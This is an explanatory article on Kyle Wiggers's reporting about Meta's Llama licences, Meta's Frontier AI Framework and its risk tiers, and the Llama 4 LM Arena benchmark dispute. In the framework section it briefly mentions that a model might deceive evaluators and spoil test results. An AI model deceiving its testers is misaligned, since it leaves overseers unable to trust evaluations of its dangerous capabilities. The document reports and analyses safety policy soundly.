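# Kyle Wiggers's coverage of Meta's Llama models and Meta's AI risk policy

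## Wiggers's reporting on Llama and the terms of Meta's licences, 2023 to 2025

Kyle Wiggers covered artificial intelligence for the technology news site TechCrunch from March 2022 to June 2025. In that time Meta released its Llama language models, from the first version in February 2023 to Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta let people download Llama and run it on their own machines, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept their leading models on servers they controlled and sold access to them. Meta called the models open source, although its licences shut out some companies and forbade some uses. In February 2025 it also published a policy on the catastrophic risks that could lead it to hold a model back, and two months later it faced a dispute over the benchmark scores it had advertised for Llama 4.

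Wiggers covered AI for the technology site VentureBeat before joining TechCrunch on 28 March 2022 (Roush, 2022, *Wiggers departs VentureBeat for TechCrunch*). He had also worked at Digital Trends and XDA Developers, which cover consumer electronics. TechCrunch made him its AI editor in March 2025, about three weeks before Llama 4 came out. Until then he had been a senior enterprise reporter (Roush, 2025, *Wiggers named AI editor at TechCrunch*). He left in June 2025 for a communications job (Roush, 2025, *AI editor Wiggers leaving TechCrunch*). Roush did not name the employer, so it is unclear from the notice whether Wiggers went to a company whose models compete with Meta's.

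### Open weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a program multiplies and adds to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next piece of text. Training adjusts these numbers over a vast body of text to improve the predictions. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, a common storage format, they take up about 140 gigabytes and fit on a portable hard drive. Anyone who has the weights and the much smaller code that does the arithmetic has a working model.

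"Open weights" means anyone may download these trained parameters, whether or not the licence meets the definition of open source. For open source AI, the Open Source Initiative also asks for code, data and a licence that guarantees the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system, according to its *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025). The Initiative is a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source for software licences.

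Someone who has downloaded a model can run it without sending Meta any data. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to legal documents or to Finnish, and it can remove the refusals its developer trained into it. Running a large model does not always require specialised hardware. In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) mentioned that he had run a 70-billion-parameter model on an Apple computer with 64 gigabytes of memory. Storing each weight in fewer bits makes this possible, and Meta used the same method to fit a 405-billion-parameter model onto a single server.

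A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Meta gave up those controls over every copy of Llama that others downloaded. Meta states in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* for developers that it cannot see a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless someone sends them to the company or publishes them. It can take the files off its own site, but it cannot remove the copies other people have made. It had learned this with the first Llama, whose weights it gave only to researchers it had approved. A week after the announcement, someone put them on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, remove the copies there, but this did not affect the copies on private computers.

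### From Llama 2 to Llama 3.3

When Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, it stopped vetting researchers one by one and allowed commercial use. The models had 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, came with versions tuned for chat, and were trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Llama 3 followed on 18 April 2024 with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than seven times as many. In Meta's own tests, the larger model beat Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet on most benchmarks.

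On 23 July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, which included new versions of the two existing sizes and a new model with 405 billion parameters. The models could take in 128,000 tokens at once, up from about 8,000. Meta called the largest "the first frontier-level open source AI model", and Willison thought its benchmark results put it level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The release brought open weights close to the best closed models of the day, which made the licence terms more important.

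The two remaining releases of 2024 were smaller. Llama 3.2, released on 25 September, consisted of text models of 1 and 3 billion parameters and "Vision" models of 11 and 90 billion, which accept images as well as text, according to Meta's table of models. Llama 3.3, released on 6 December, was a single text model of 70 billion parameters, which Meta offers as a replacement for the 3.1 model of the same size. Both of the Llama 4 models that Meta released on 5 April 2025 accepted images, which had a legal consequence in Europe.

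### What the licences allow and forbid

Each version of Llama has its own licence, and anyone who uses the model accepts the terms. Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, users may run, copy, modify and redistribute the model anywhere in the world, free of charge, and they own their modifications. Meta kept those rights in every later version. A user who sues anyone claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe the user's own intellectual property loses the licence on the day of filing.

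Under the best-known restriction, a company needs Meta's permission if its products and services, counted together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the version's release. Meta may refuse for any reason, and until it agrees, the company has no rights under the licence, even for an internal experiment. The count covers everything the company offers, whether or not it uses Llama, and Meta includes the users of hardware devices. As worded, the test covers only that one month, so a firm that grows past 700 million users afterwards keeps its rights to that version and faces a new count when the next one is released. Fortune (2023) observed that the number seemed to put Llama 2 off limits to a few of Meta's social media rivals, such as Snapchat, which had reached 750 million monthly users. Someone who receives Llama as part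 of a finished product from another licensee is exempt.

Meta also dropped a second restriction. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences forbade using the models or their outputs to improve any other large language model. This restricted a common technique, in which developers have a strong model write thousands of examples and then train a smaller or newer model on them. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) compares the texts and shows that Meta deleted the clause in July 2024. Meta presented the change as a way to allow synthetic data generation and distillation, the training of a small model to imitate a large one. The change probably had little practical effect on researchers, since most of them had been ignoring the ban, according to Willison. Companies with legal departments had more to gain. Meta's FAQ describes the old rule as covering any AI model, "LLM or otherwise",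 but the ban in the contract covered only language models.

A naming requirement replaced the ban. The Llama 2 licence required distributors only to pass on the licence and keep a copyright notice in a text file. The Llama 3 licence also required them to display "Built with Meta Llama 3" and to put "Llama 3" at the start of the name of any model improved with it. Since Llama 3.1, the required words have been "Built with Llama" and "Llama", and the naming rule has also covered models that contain no part of Llama but were trained on its outputs. As examples of how prominent the display must be, Meta says that a mention in the first few sentences of an "about" page is enough, but a footnote or a line on the last page of a four-page article is not.

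The licence binds users to a separate acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Meta bars crimes such as terrorism, trafficking and the exploitation of children, along with malware, fraud, disinformation, spam and the unlicensed practice of medicine or law. It also bars uses that risk death or injury, including military work, weapons development, illegal drugs and the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta gives the example of an electricity company, which may not use Llama to manage a city's grid but may use it for unrelated work. By the time of the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), Meta had added references to American statutes on biological and chemical weapons and a ban on removing a model's safety measures.

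Meta can also waive its prohibitions. In November 2024 it approved the use of Llama by American government agencies and defence contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen Hamilton and Palantir, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024). Mobile World Live reported that Meta was extending the offer to agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended such uses as "responsible and ethical" and said they would help American leadership in AI. Five months later the Llama 4 policy still banned military use, and the ban still applies to everyone without an arrangement with Meta.

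It is doubtful that the policy does much to prevent harm. If a user breaks it, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. But Meta cannot see what people do with their copies, so it relies on breaches becoming public or being reported to an email address it provides. Licence terms also tend to get lost as models are passed on. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where a model was used in an application, developers had dropped restrictive clauses by relicensing under permissive terms. That figure covers restrictive licences in general, with no separate rate for Llama, but it suggests that many downstream users never learn what they have agreed to.

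The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from the Japanese research group LLM-jp, makes a related argument against custom licences, which is that people who intend misuse may ignore the terms while responsible users bear the legal and administrative costs of following them. The argument is strong when the user is an anonymous malware writer, but weaker when it is a power company or a hospital, which has a reputation and assets to lose and will usually obey a contract.

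The last restriction applies to the European Union. Starting with Llama 3.2, Meta has withheld the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The clause is in the acceptable use policy and exempts end users of a product that contains such a model. In Llama 3.2 it affected the two Vision models but not the two text models. Meta repeated the clause for Llama 3.3, which has no multimodal model. In Llama 4 it covers the entire release.

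Whether a company may use Llama therefore depends on the version as much as on the company.

| Version | Release | Training other models on its outputs | Naming duties | EU limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | Forbidden for other language models | None | None |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | Forbidden for other language models | "Built with Meta Llama 3"; names begin "Llama 3" | None |
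| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | Permitted | "Built with Llama"; names begin "Llama" | None |
| Llama 3.2 | 25 September 2024 | Permitted | As for 3.1 | 11B and 90B models |
| Llama 3.3 | 6 December 2024 | Permitted | As for 3.1 | No effect: text only |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | Permitted | As for 3.1 | Both models |

Suppose a photo-sharing company with its head office in Lyon and 40 million monthly users considers using Llama 3.2 in October 2024 to summarise comment threads and describe pictures to blind users. The relevant month for the user count is August 2024, and 40 million is far below the threshold, so the company needs no permission from Meta. If a group with 800 million users owned the company, the group's users would count too. Neither feature is a forbidden use, provided the company does not pass the summaries off as human writing and tells its users about any known dangers.

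The company may use the 3-billion-parameter text model to summarise threads if it displays the words "Built with Llama", but because of where its head office is, it may not use the Vision models to describe the pictures. If it then decided to train its own model, Lumen, on text written by Llama 3.1's largest model, the licence would allow this but require any released version to be called "Llama Lumen". Training Lumen on text from Llama 3 would have broken that model's licence. The company also cannot use any of the Llama 4 models released in April 2025. If its head office were in Montreal, Meta's guidance would let the same developers in Lyon use the multimodal models for the same work.

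### The dispute over "open source"

The Open Source Initiative objected as soon as Llama 2 came out. Points 5 and 6 of its definition of open source bar a licence from discriminating against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the organisation argued that the 700-million-user threshold breaks the rule on persons and the acceptable use policy breaks the rule on fields. It complained that Meta had confused open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions", but did not dispute that Meta was entitled to hold back competitors.

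The rule on fields exists because nobody can foresee what a technology will be good for. The Initiative gave the example of the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, which engineers have put into medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets without asking permission. A ban on work with controlled substances or critical infrastructure could block valuable uses along with dangerous ones. The Initiative sees problems even with requiring users to obey the law, because laws conflict between countries and some are unjust. Someone who accepts this reasoning could still want restrictions on a model that could help build a weapon. They would then conclude that such a model should not be open source, which is not Meta's position.

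The dispute widened on 28 October 2024, when the Initiative published a definition written for AI. It requires the same freedoms as the software definition and adds that developers must give details of their training data, which Meta had not fully done for Llama. Meta rejected the definition. "There is no single open source AI definition," a spokesperson said, arguing that earlier definitions did not fit the complexity of fast-moving AI models. Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) took the statement from The Verge, while GZERO Media credited it to TechCrunch without naming a reporter. By GZERO's account, the statement appeared in Wiggers's publication, but this does not establish that he wrote the article.

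Meta's reply has some force against the demand for training data. It is unclear how far a definition written for source code applies to a file of trained numbers, and the Open Source Initiative itself had allowed in its first statement that the term might not apply to language models at all. But the reply does not answer the original objection to limits on who may use the models and for what, since such limits mean the same thing for a language model as for a spreadsheet. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Initiative argued that Llama 3 failed the old definition and that nobody needed the new one to see it. It overstated one detail by claiming that the newer licences exclude everyone in the European Union from using the model. The exclusion covers only multimodal models, and end users are exempt.

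Meta describes Llama more carefully in its guidance than in its publicity. In its FAQ, Meta answers the question of whether Llama is open source by saying that the models come under "a bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protections against misuse, rather than by saying yes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was still arguing for open source in an essay in August 2026.

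One suggested motive for keeping the open source label is legal. The EU's AI Act has special rules for open source models and does not tie them to the Initiative's definition, so a company might gain by using the term. Willison (2025) examined this theory in *Maybe Meta’s Llama claims to be open source because of the EU AI act*, but it remains a conjecture. A day later, Willison (2025) wrote that competition from Google's Gemma 3, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen had made Llama's terms a growing liability, restrictive enough to decide a developer's choice between otherwise similar models. LLM-jp later released its own models under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence with no user threshold and no list of forbidden uses.

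## Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

On 3 February 2025 TechCrunch published Wiggers's report "Meta says it may stop development of AI systems it deems too risky". Meta had just released its Frontier AI Framework, its first policy on catastrophic AI risk. Wiggers began with Zuckerberg's pledge to make artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly anything a person can, openly available, and contrasted it with the framework, in which Meta described models it would not release. The newsletter Ben's Bites linked to the story as *Meta defines the types of AI systems that it deems too risky* and named Wiggers as its author. Tom's Guide credited TechCrunch with spotting the document in *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*.

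The contrast was fair, although Meta did not withdraw the pledge. It wrote in its announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), that "open sourcing AI is not optional." In the framework, it said it intended to keep releasing models openly, but it added written exceptions.

In May 2024, Meta was one of sixteen companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under these commitments, each company must explain how it will keep risks within thresholds, and must not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot do so. The UK government announced that the companies' policies were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and Meta published its own a week before it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a published policy by December 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*,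 Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) name six signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

### From outcomes to tests

*Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (Meta, 2025) starts with a list of catastrophic outcomes and works backwards through the events that could lead to each one. Several other developers instead set their thresholds by capability, such as a model's skill at finding software flaws. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) treats Meta separately from the other companies it compares because Meta calls its limits "risk thresholds".

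To be on the list, a risk has to meet four criteria:

- Plausible: Meta can identify a chain of causes leading to the outcome, and at least one threat scenario along it that testers can simulate.
- Catastrophic: the effects would be large, devastating and possibly irreversible.
- Net new: nobody can bring about the outcome with existing tools, at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill.
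- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm comes at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

Six outcomes passed, three of which involve computers. The first is a fully automated break-in at a large company that keeps its software up to date and requires multi-factor authentication. The second is the automated discovery and exploitation of serious, unknown flaws in popular software before its makers can fix them. The third is widespread economic damage from long-running scams, such as romance scams.

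Meta lists three chemical and biological outcomes: people with low or moderate skill obtaining known medium-impact weapons, skilled groups obtaining high-impact biological weapons comparable to known ones, and skilled groups developing new high-impact biological weapons. Meta withheld the detailed steps for security reasons and said that its models could not yet do any of this.

All six outcomes are forms of misuse by people. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* called it strange to leave out the dangers of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, when experts expected agents to be a major trend that year. Meta did mention deception by a model, but as something that could spoil test results. It also said it wanted to avoid spreading its efforts across "theoretical risks". That is a defensible way to set priorities, but Stelling and colleagues point out that Meta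 never explained why the risks it excluded don't meet its four criteria.

For each outcome, Meta wrote one or more threat scenarios describing how someone could use a model to bring it about. Each scenario covers an essential part of causing the outcome. Meta reasons that if the model cannot enable an attacker to complete that part, nobody can use the model to cause the catastrophe. This holds for an attacker who has no other way to complete that part, but not for one who already has the skill or another tool for it and wants Meta's model for the rest.

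Each scenario comes with examples of enabling capabilities, the abilities a model would need to carry it out. For the corporate break-in, the example is solving complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional. Testers look for these capabilities in an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. If the model falls short, training continues and they keep monitoring it. If it does well enough, they test whether it can carry out the whole scenario, giving it the extra software an attacker might add. They may also run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with a control group that has textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or demands further safeguards.

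The results place the model in one of three tiers:

| Tier and decision | Test | Access and security | Next steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical: stop development | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment | A small number of experts; protection against hacking and theft as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" | Pause, try to reduce the risk to moderate, and look for remaining barriers to the outcome |
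| High: do not release | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable anyone to carry one out | A core research team; protection against hacking and theft | Reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate: release | The model gives no significant uplift towards a scenario | Depends on how Meta releases the model | Mitigations depend on test results and the type of release |

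Meta's policy is inconsistent about which models it covers. The introduction includes models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but the list of definitions includes only those that exceed them.

### A model in the high and critical tiers

Suppose Meta plans to train a model called Heron and publish its weights. Before training, staff compare Heron's expected abilities with those of existing models. The first checkpoint is good at using websites and following long plans, the capabilities Meta lists for the fraud scenario, so testers have Heron play a scammer against simulated victims. It writes persuasive messages but loses track of its story after a week and never gets as far as moving the money.

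In an uplift study, however, people using Heron run mock scams much faster than the control group. Heron gives significant uplift without fully enabling the scenario, so it belongs in the high tier. Meta can keep training it, but only a core research team may use it, and Meta may not release it until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

Three months later, a new checkpoint runs the entire scam unaided for much less than criminals charge for the same services, and no other model can do it. Meta pauses development. Its engineers train Heron to refuse, but this does not make the planned release safe, because anyone who downloaded the weights could train the refusals away.

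Meta also holds a threat modelling exercise, as its policy requires. The experts conclude that a gang would need thousands of bank accounts in other people's names to do widespread damage, and that Heron cannot get them. Meta adds a scenario about the accounts to its framework and reruns the tests. Heron gives significant help with the new scenario but cannot complete it, so Meta can move the model to the high tier and resume development.

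Meta could also have changed its release plan and offered Heron only through its own products, where it could filter requests and close scammers' accounts. If those measures worked well enough, the same model would not be critical, because the test applies to the deployment Meta proposes.

For a company that publishes weights, this makes the high tier stricter than it looks. Meta gives four examples of mitigation: fine-tuning, filtering out misuse, screening users by sanctions lists and location, and releasing a model in stages. Fine-tuning and filtering offer little protection once people run their own copies, and screening cannot stop approved users from passing the weights on. A staged release gives others time to prepare but does not make the model less capable. Meta would therefore probably have to keep a high-risk model's weights private.

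### "May stop" and "will stop"

The headline on Wiggers's report used the word "may", but Meta wrote that it "will stop development" of a critical model whose risk it cannot mitigate. "May" understated Meta's promise, though it was reasonable as a forecast because so much has to happen before the promise applies.

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI compared twelve companies' policies and found that only Meta's had both a clear commitment to halt development and a clear process for deciding when to do so. They still gave Meta 50% on this criterion. Three other companies got the same score, and none scored higher. They had reservations about the words "uniquely enable", which make the commitment depend on what other tools can already do.

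Reclassification is another weakness, because Meta decides whether a real obstacle still prevents the catastrophe, writes the new scenario and amends the policy, all while an expensive model goes unused. Outside experts take part only "where relevant". Stelling and colleagues scored Meta 0% for internal audit and 10% for external audit. There is still a good argument for allowing reclassification, since a real obstacle would make the model less dangerous than the first tests suggested, and a model in the high tier remains unreleased.

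Security matters more once development has stopped, because the weights still exist and stealing them could do as much harm as releasing them. Yet Meta promises to protect critical models only as far as is "commercially practicable", a limit that the trade publication IoT World Today quoted in *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems*. Meta attached no such condition to the high tier, so its promise, read literally, is firmer for the less dangerous models.

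No American law required Meta to keep any of these promises when it made them, as the Center for AI Policy complained. California's SB 53 has partly changed that. A company can now be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, though it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. Meta's framework leaves so much to judgement that it would be hard to enforce this way.

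### Uniqueness and uplift

The Center for AI Policy also asked what "uniquely" meant, and whether Meta's model would still count if another company's model or a small group of human experts could do the same thing. Meta's definition partly answers this. A model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If a rival's model would serve the attacker just as well, Meta's does not uniquely enable the scenario and cannot be critical.

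One argument for judging a model this way is that withholding it does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and everyone else loses a useful tool. But the rival may still be able to withdraw its model, which Meta cannot do with published weights. Another risk, according to Stelling and colleagues, is that if one developer lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. They also report the opposing view of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company when its competitors are less strict. In its 2026 revision, Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute".

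The three tiers also do not fit together neatly. A model that can carry out a scenario, but not uniquely, does not meet the definition of critical. It does not meet the definition of high either, because that tier is for models that do not enable any scenario. That leaves moderate, but only if the model does not provide significant uplift, which Meta measures against tools that include existing AI models.

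A moving baseline can hide a gradual rise in danger. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a dangerous task with textbooks and the internet, existing AI models have raised the figure to 20%, and a new model raises it to 26%. The uplift is 6 percentage points by Meta's method, although AI has added 21 in total. If Meta judged 6 points insignificant, it could release the model, and the baseline for the next one would be 26%.

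Meta gives no number at which uplift becomes significant. It says the science of evaluation is not yet robust enough for "definitive quantitative metrics", so experts weigh the evidence and senior managers make the final assessment. Stelling and colleagues accept that a fixed set of numbers might not always be adequate, but argue that Meta should still publish the tests and provisional limits it uses. Their detailed scoring gives Meta 0% for numerical risk thresholds, yet their summary of its strengths credits it with "more clearly quantitatively defined" thresholds, even though the policy contains no such numbers. They also criticise Meta for promising to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without saying what would be low enough.

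The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model crosses a threshold only if it shows all the enabling capabilities for a threat, so a model that helps with a single important step would not cross it. This objection is too sweeping. The initial tests do look for the full set, but a model can reach the high tier by greatly improving performance on "key capabilities or tasks", and Meta can order an uplift study on other grounds. The objection is stronger against the critical tier, which a model cannot reach by giving only partial help.

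### Meta's case for its approach

Meta argues that thresholds based on outcomes stay relevant longer than those based on capabilities. A list of dangerous skills goes out of date as models change, but a company will want to prevent the theft of its secrets as much in five years as it does now. Limiting a skill would also restrict its good uses. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps the people who repair the software as well as those who attack it.

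Outsiders also learn more from this approach about what a company fears. Stelling and colleagues found that only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways, and they scored Meta highest of the twelve for risk modelling. But outcomes are harder to test for. An examiner can count how many hacking challenges a model solves, but whether a catastrophe would happen without that model depends on attackers, defenders and the other tools on the market.

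Starting from catastrophic outcomes also sets a high threshold, most obviously for cyber risks. The break-in scenario requires a model to fully automate an attack on a well-defended company. A model that automated most of an attack on a hospital with old software would not meet that threshold, even if the hospital had to turn patients away. Meta can answer that the harm is not "net new" because criminals already attack such targets. That explains why the list omits the hospital case, but making an existing crime cheaper and more frequent can still do great damage. Meta recognised this when it included scams for their scale and cost, even though scams are not new.

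For models below the critical tier, Meta also says it will consider both risks and benefits when deciding how to develop and release them. It admits that the benefits are as hard to quantify as the risks, since the value of better scientific research, for example, may take years to appear. It does not explain how weighing benefits fits with the flat instruction not to release high-risk models. On the plainest reading, benefits cannot override that instruction, but they could still influence managers deciding whether an uplift is "significant".

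Meta claims that open release improves safety testing because outside researchers can examine the models. These researchers can find dangers that Meta's staff missed, but usually only after the weights are public. Meta says it may re-evaluate models when it revises the framework, and it lists better monitoring of released open models as a subject for research. Neither would let Meta withdraw a released model that turned out to belong in the high tier.

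Stelling and colleagues gave the framework an overall score of 21%, fourth among the twelve companies, behind Anthropic at 34%, OpenAI at 33% and the Emirati company G42 at 24%. They scored only what the companies had written down. AI Lab Watch, whose assessment also covers other safety practices, gave Meta 5%.

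## The Llama 4 launch and its benchmark scores, April 2025

Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday 5 April 2025, two months after publishing the framework. Weekend launches are rare for a product of this size, and when someone asked Zuckerberg about the timing, he replied, "That's when it was ready" (The Verge, *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*, 2025). He had raised expectations in January by telling investors that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (Willison, 2025). The day before the release, The Information reported that Meta had delayed the launch because the model fell short of the company's expectations in reasoning and mathematics (Jaiswal, *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4*, 2025).

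Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth. The figures below come from Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) and from *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent technical summary.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Experts | Maximum input | Status at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 16 | 10 million tokens | Released |
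| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 128 | 1 million tokens | Released |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | 16 | Not stated | Still in training |

Behemoth served as a teacher for the smaller models. Meta trained Maverick to predict the actual next token in the text and also to match the probabilities that Behemoth gave to all possible next tokens.

### How a mixture of experts works

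Earlier Llama models used every parameter for every token. Llama 4 was Meta's first "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of them for each token. In some of the layers that process each token in turn, Meta replaced one large block of parameters with many separate blocks, called experts, and a router that picks an expert for each token. In Maverick, these layers alternate with ordinary ones, and each expert layer sends a token to one of 128 experts and to a shared expert that processes every token. Maverick therefore uses about 4% of its parameters on any one token, and Scout about 16%.

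The router chooses experts separately for each token, so a single sentence can pass through many of them, and nobody assigns them subjects such as maths or science. The word "expert" can misleadingly suggest such a division, and ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* described one in its example of a maths question that doesn't need the parts for science or language.

The design saves computation but not memory, because any of the experts may be used for the next token, so all of them must stay loaded. At two bytes per parameter, Maverick takes up about 800 gigabytes, compared with 140 for the largest Llama 2 model. Meta also offered a version with one byte per parameter, which fits on a single server of Nvidia H100 chips, and said that Scout could run on one such chip at half a byte per parameter. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued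 in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) that saving computation rather than memory was the wrong choice for many of Llama's most loyal users. Academics and hobbyists are often short of memory, and a company that gives its weights away does not pay to run them.

### How LM Arena turns votes into ratings

The score that drew the most attention at the launch came from LM Arena, a public leaderboard also known as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models it has chosen. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which uses the site's data, describes this anonymity as a strength because people can't vote based on a model's reputation.

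LM Arena took its first rating method from chess. If two models have Elo scores a and b, the probability that the first one wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

*CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), a set of University at Buffalo course notes on chess data, gives the same formula with different letters. For a 100-point lead, the exponent is −0.25 and ten to that power is about 0.56, so the higher-rated model should win 1/1.56, or about 64%, of the votes. With a 20-point lead, it should win only 53%. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a score of 1417 can't be interpreted without the other models' scores.

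In chess, a player's Elo rating changes after every game, by more when the result is a surprise. Arena found that ratings calculated this way varied too much, so it switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses all the votes together to find the ratings that make the recorded results most likely. People still call these ratings Elo scores. The order of the votes no longer matters, and a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. If one model wins 50 of 100 votes against another, ties 28 and loses 22, it is credited with 64 wins and rated about 100 points higher. The method assumes that each model stays the same while votes are collected.

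This kind of rating measures what voters like. If they prefer long, friendly, well-formatted answers, a developer can raise a model's rating by training it to write them, even if the model becomes no more accurate.

### The first week

On 5 April, Meta advertised Maverick's performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version second, below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Cheated on AI Benchmarks*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, used the same wording in a launch post that Willison reproduced. In smaller print, Meta added that it had "optimized" this version "for conversationality". A careful reader could tell from this that the score belonged to a special version, but it was harder to tell that this version was not available to download.

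Wiggers reported the difference on Sunday 6 April, under the headline "Meta's benchmarks for its new AI models are a bit misleading". He wrote in the opening, which Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks* quotes under his name, that the version on LM Arena seemed to differ from the one "widely available to developers". Others noticed it too. The Verge credited TechCrunch with the first report, but also described AI researchers finding the discrepancy in Meta's documentation, and Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* mentioned several posts on X about differences in behaviour. Lambert wrote on Monday that "many, many people" had found the model on LM Arena drastically different from the one on other services. He called Meta's presentation "sneaky" and the results "fake". He also thought the released model had the better tone, calling it "quite smart"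 and saying the experimental one came across as juvenile.

On the same Monday, 7 April, Al-Dahle denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on benchmark questions. Birchtree wrongly presented this as Meta's answer to Wiggers's report, which opened with the two versions of Maverick. Al-Dahle's denial did not dispute that there were two. A spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, did address the two versions, telling The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that the experimental version was chat-optimised and "also performs well on LMArena". AINews later credited a nearly identical version of the second statement to TechCrunch.

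Two days after the launch, LM Arena said that Meta's reading of LM Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model "was a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison (2025) quoted the statement on 8 April. LM Arena promised to revise its rules, add the released Maverick to the leaderboard and publish more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with prompts, answers and votes. The experimental version's answers in these battles were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LM Arena turned on a setting that corrects for length and formatting, experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth.

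By 12 April, the released Maverick had its own rank, 32nd. The Decoder pointed out that the gaps between neighbouring models were often marginal and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the drop of thirty places may be less serious than it looks. Still, the low rank shows that Meta's headline score was a poor guide to how voters would judge the released model.

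### Two separate allegations

Meta's critics were making two different accusations that week, and the evidence for them is very unequal.

Meta disclosed that it had entered a specially tuned version of Maverick on LM Arena. In a podcast interview that Willison (2025) quoted on 1 May, Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could be "way at the top", while the released version had "no tuning for that at all". He gave this as a reason to distrust such leaderboards and to judge models by how people use Meta's products.

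How bad this was is debatable. The Verge found that the rules did not explicitly forbid it. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* agreed, and noted that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name on the site. The Decoder thought that other developers probably optimised for the leaderboard too. But Meta quoted the score in an announcement inviting people to download Maverick, and used it in a claim about value for money. Since the experimental version wrote longer answers, each answer would have cost more at the same price per token. Willison told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me", because he could not use the model that had received it.

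The other accusation was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, the fixed lists of questions that make up most benchmarks. A model trained on the questions can memorize the answers, which raises its score without making it better at anything else. If true, this would cast doubt on the scores Meta published for the released models, such as Maverick's 69.8% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The largest Llama 3.1 model scored 49.0% on the same test. Training on test sets could not easily explain the LM Arena result, because visitors to that site keep writing new prompts.

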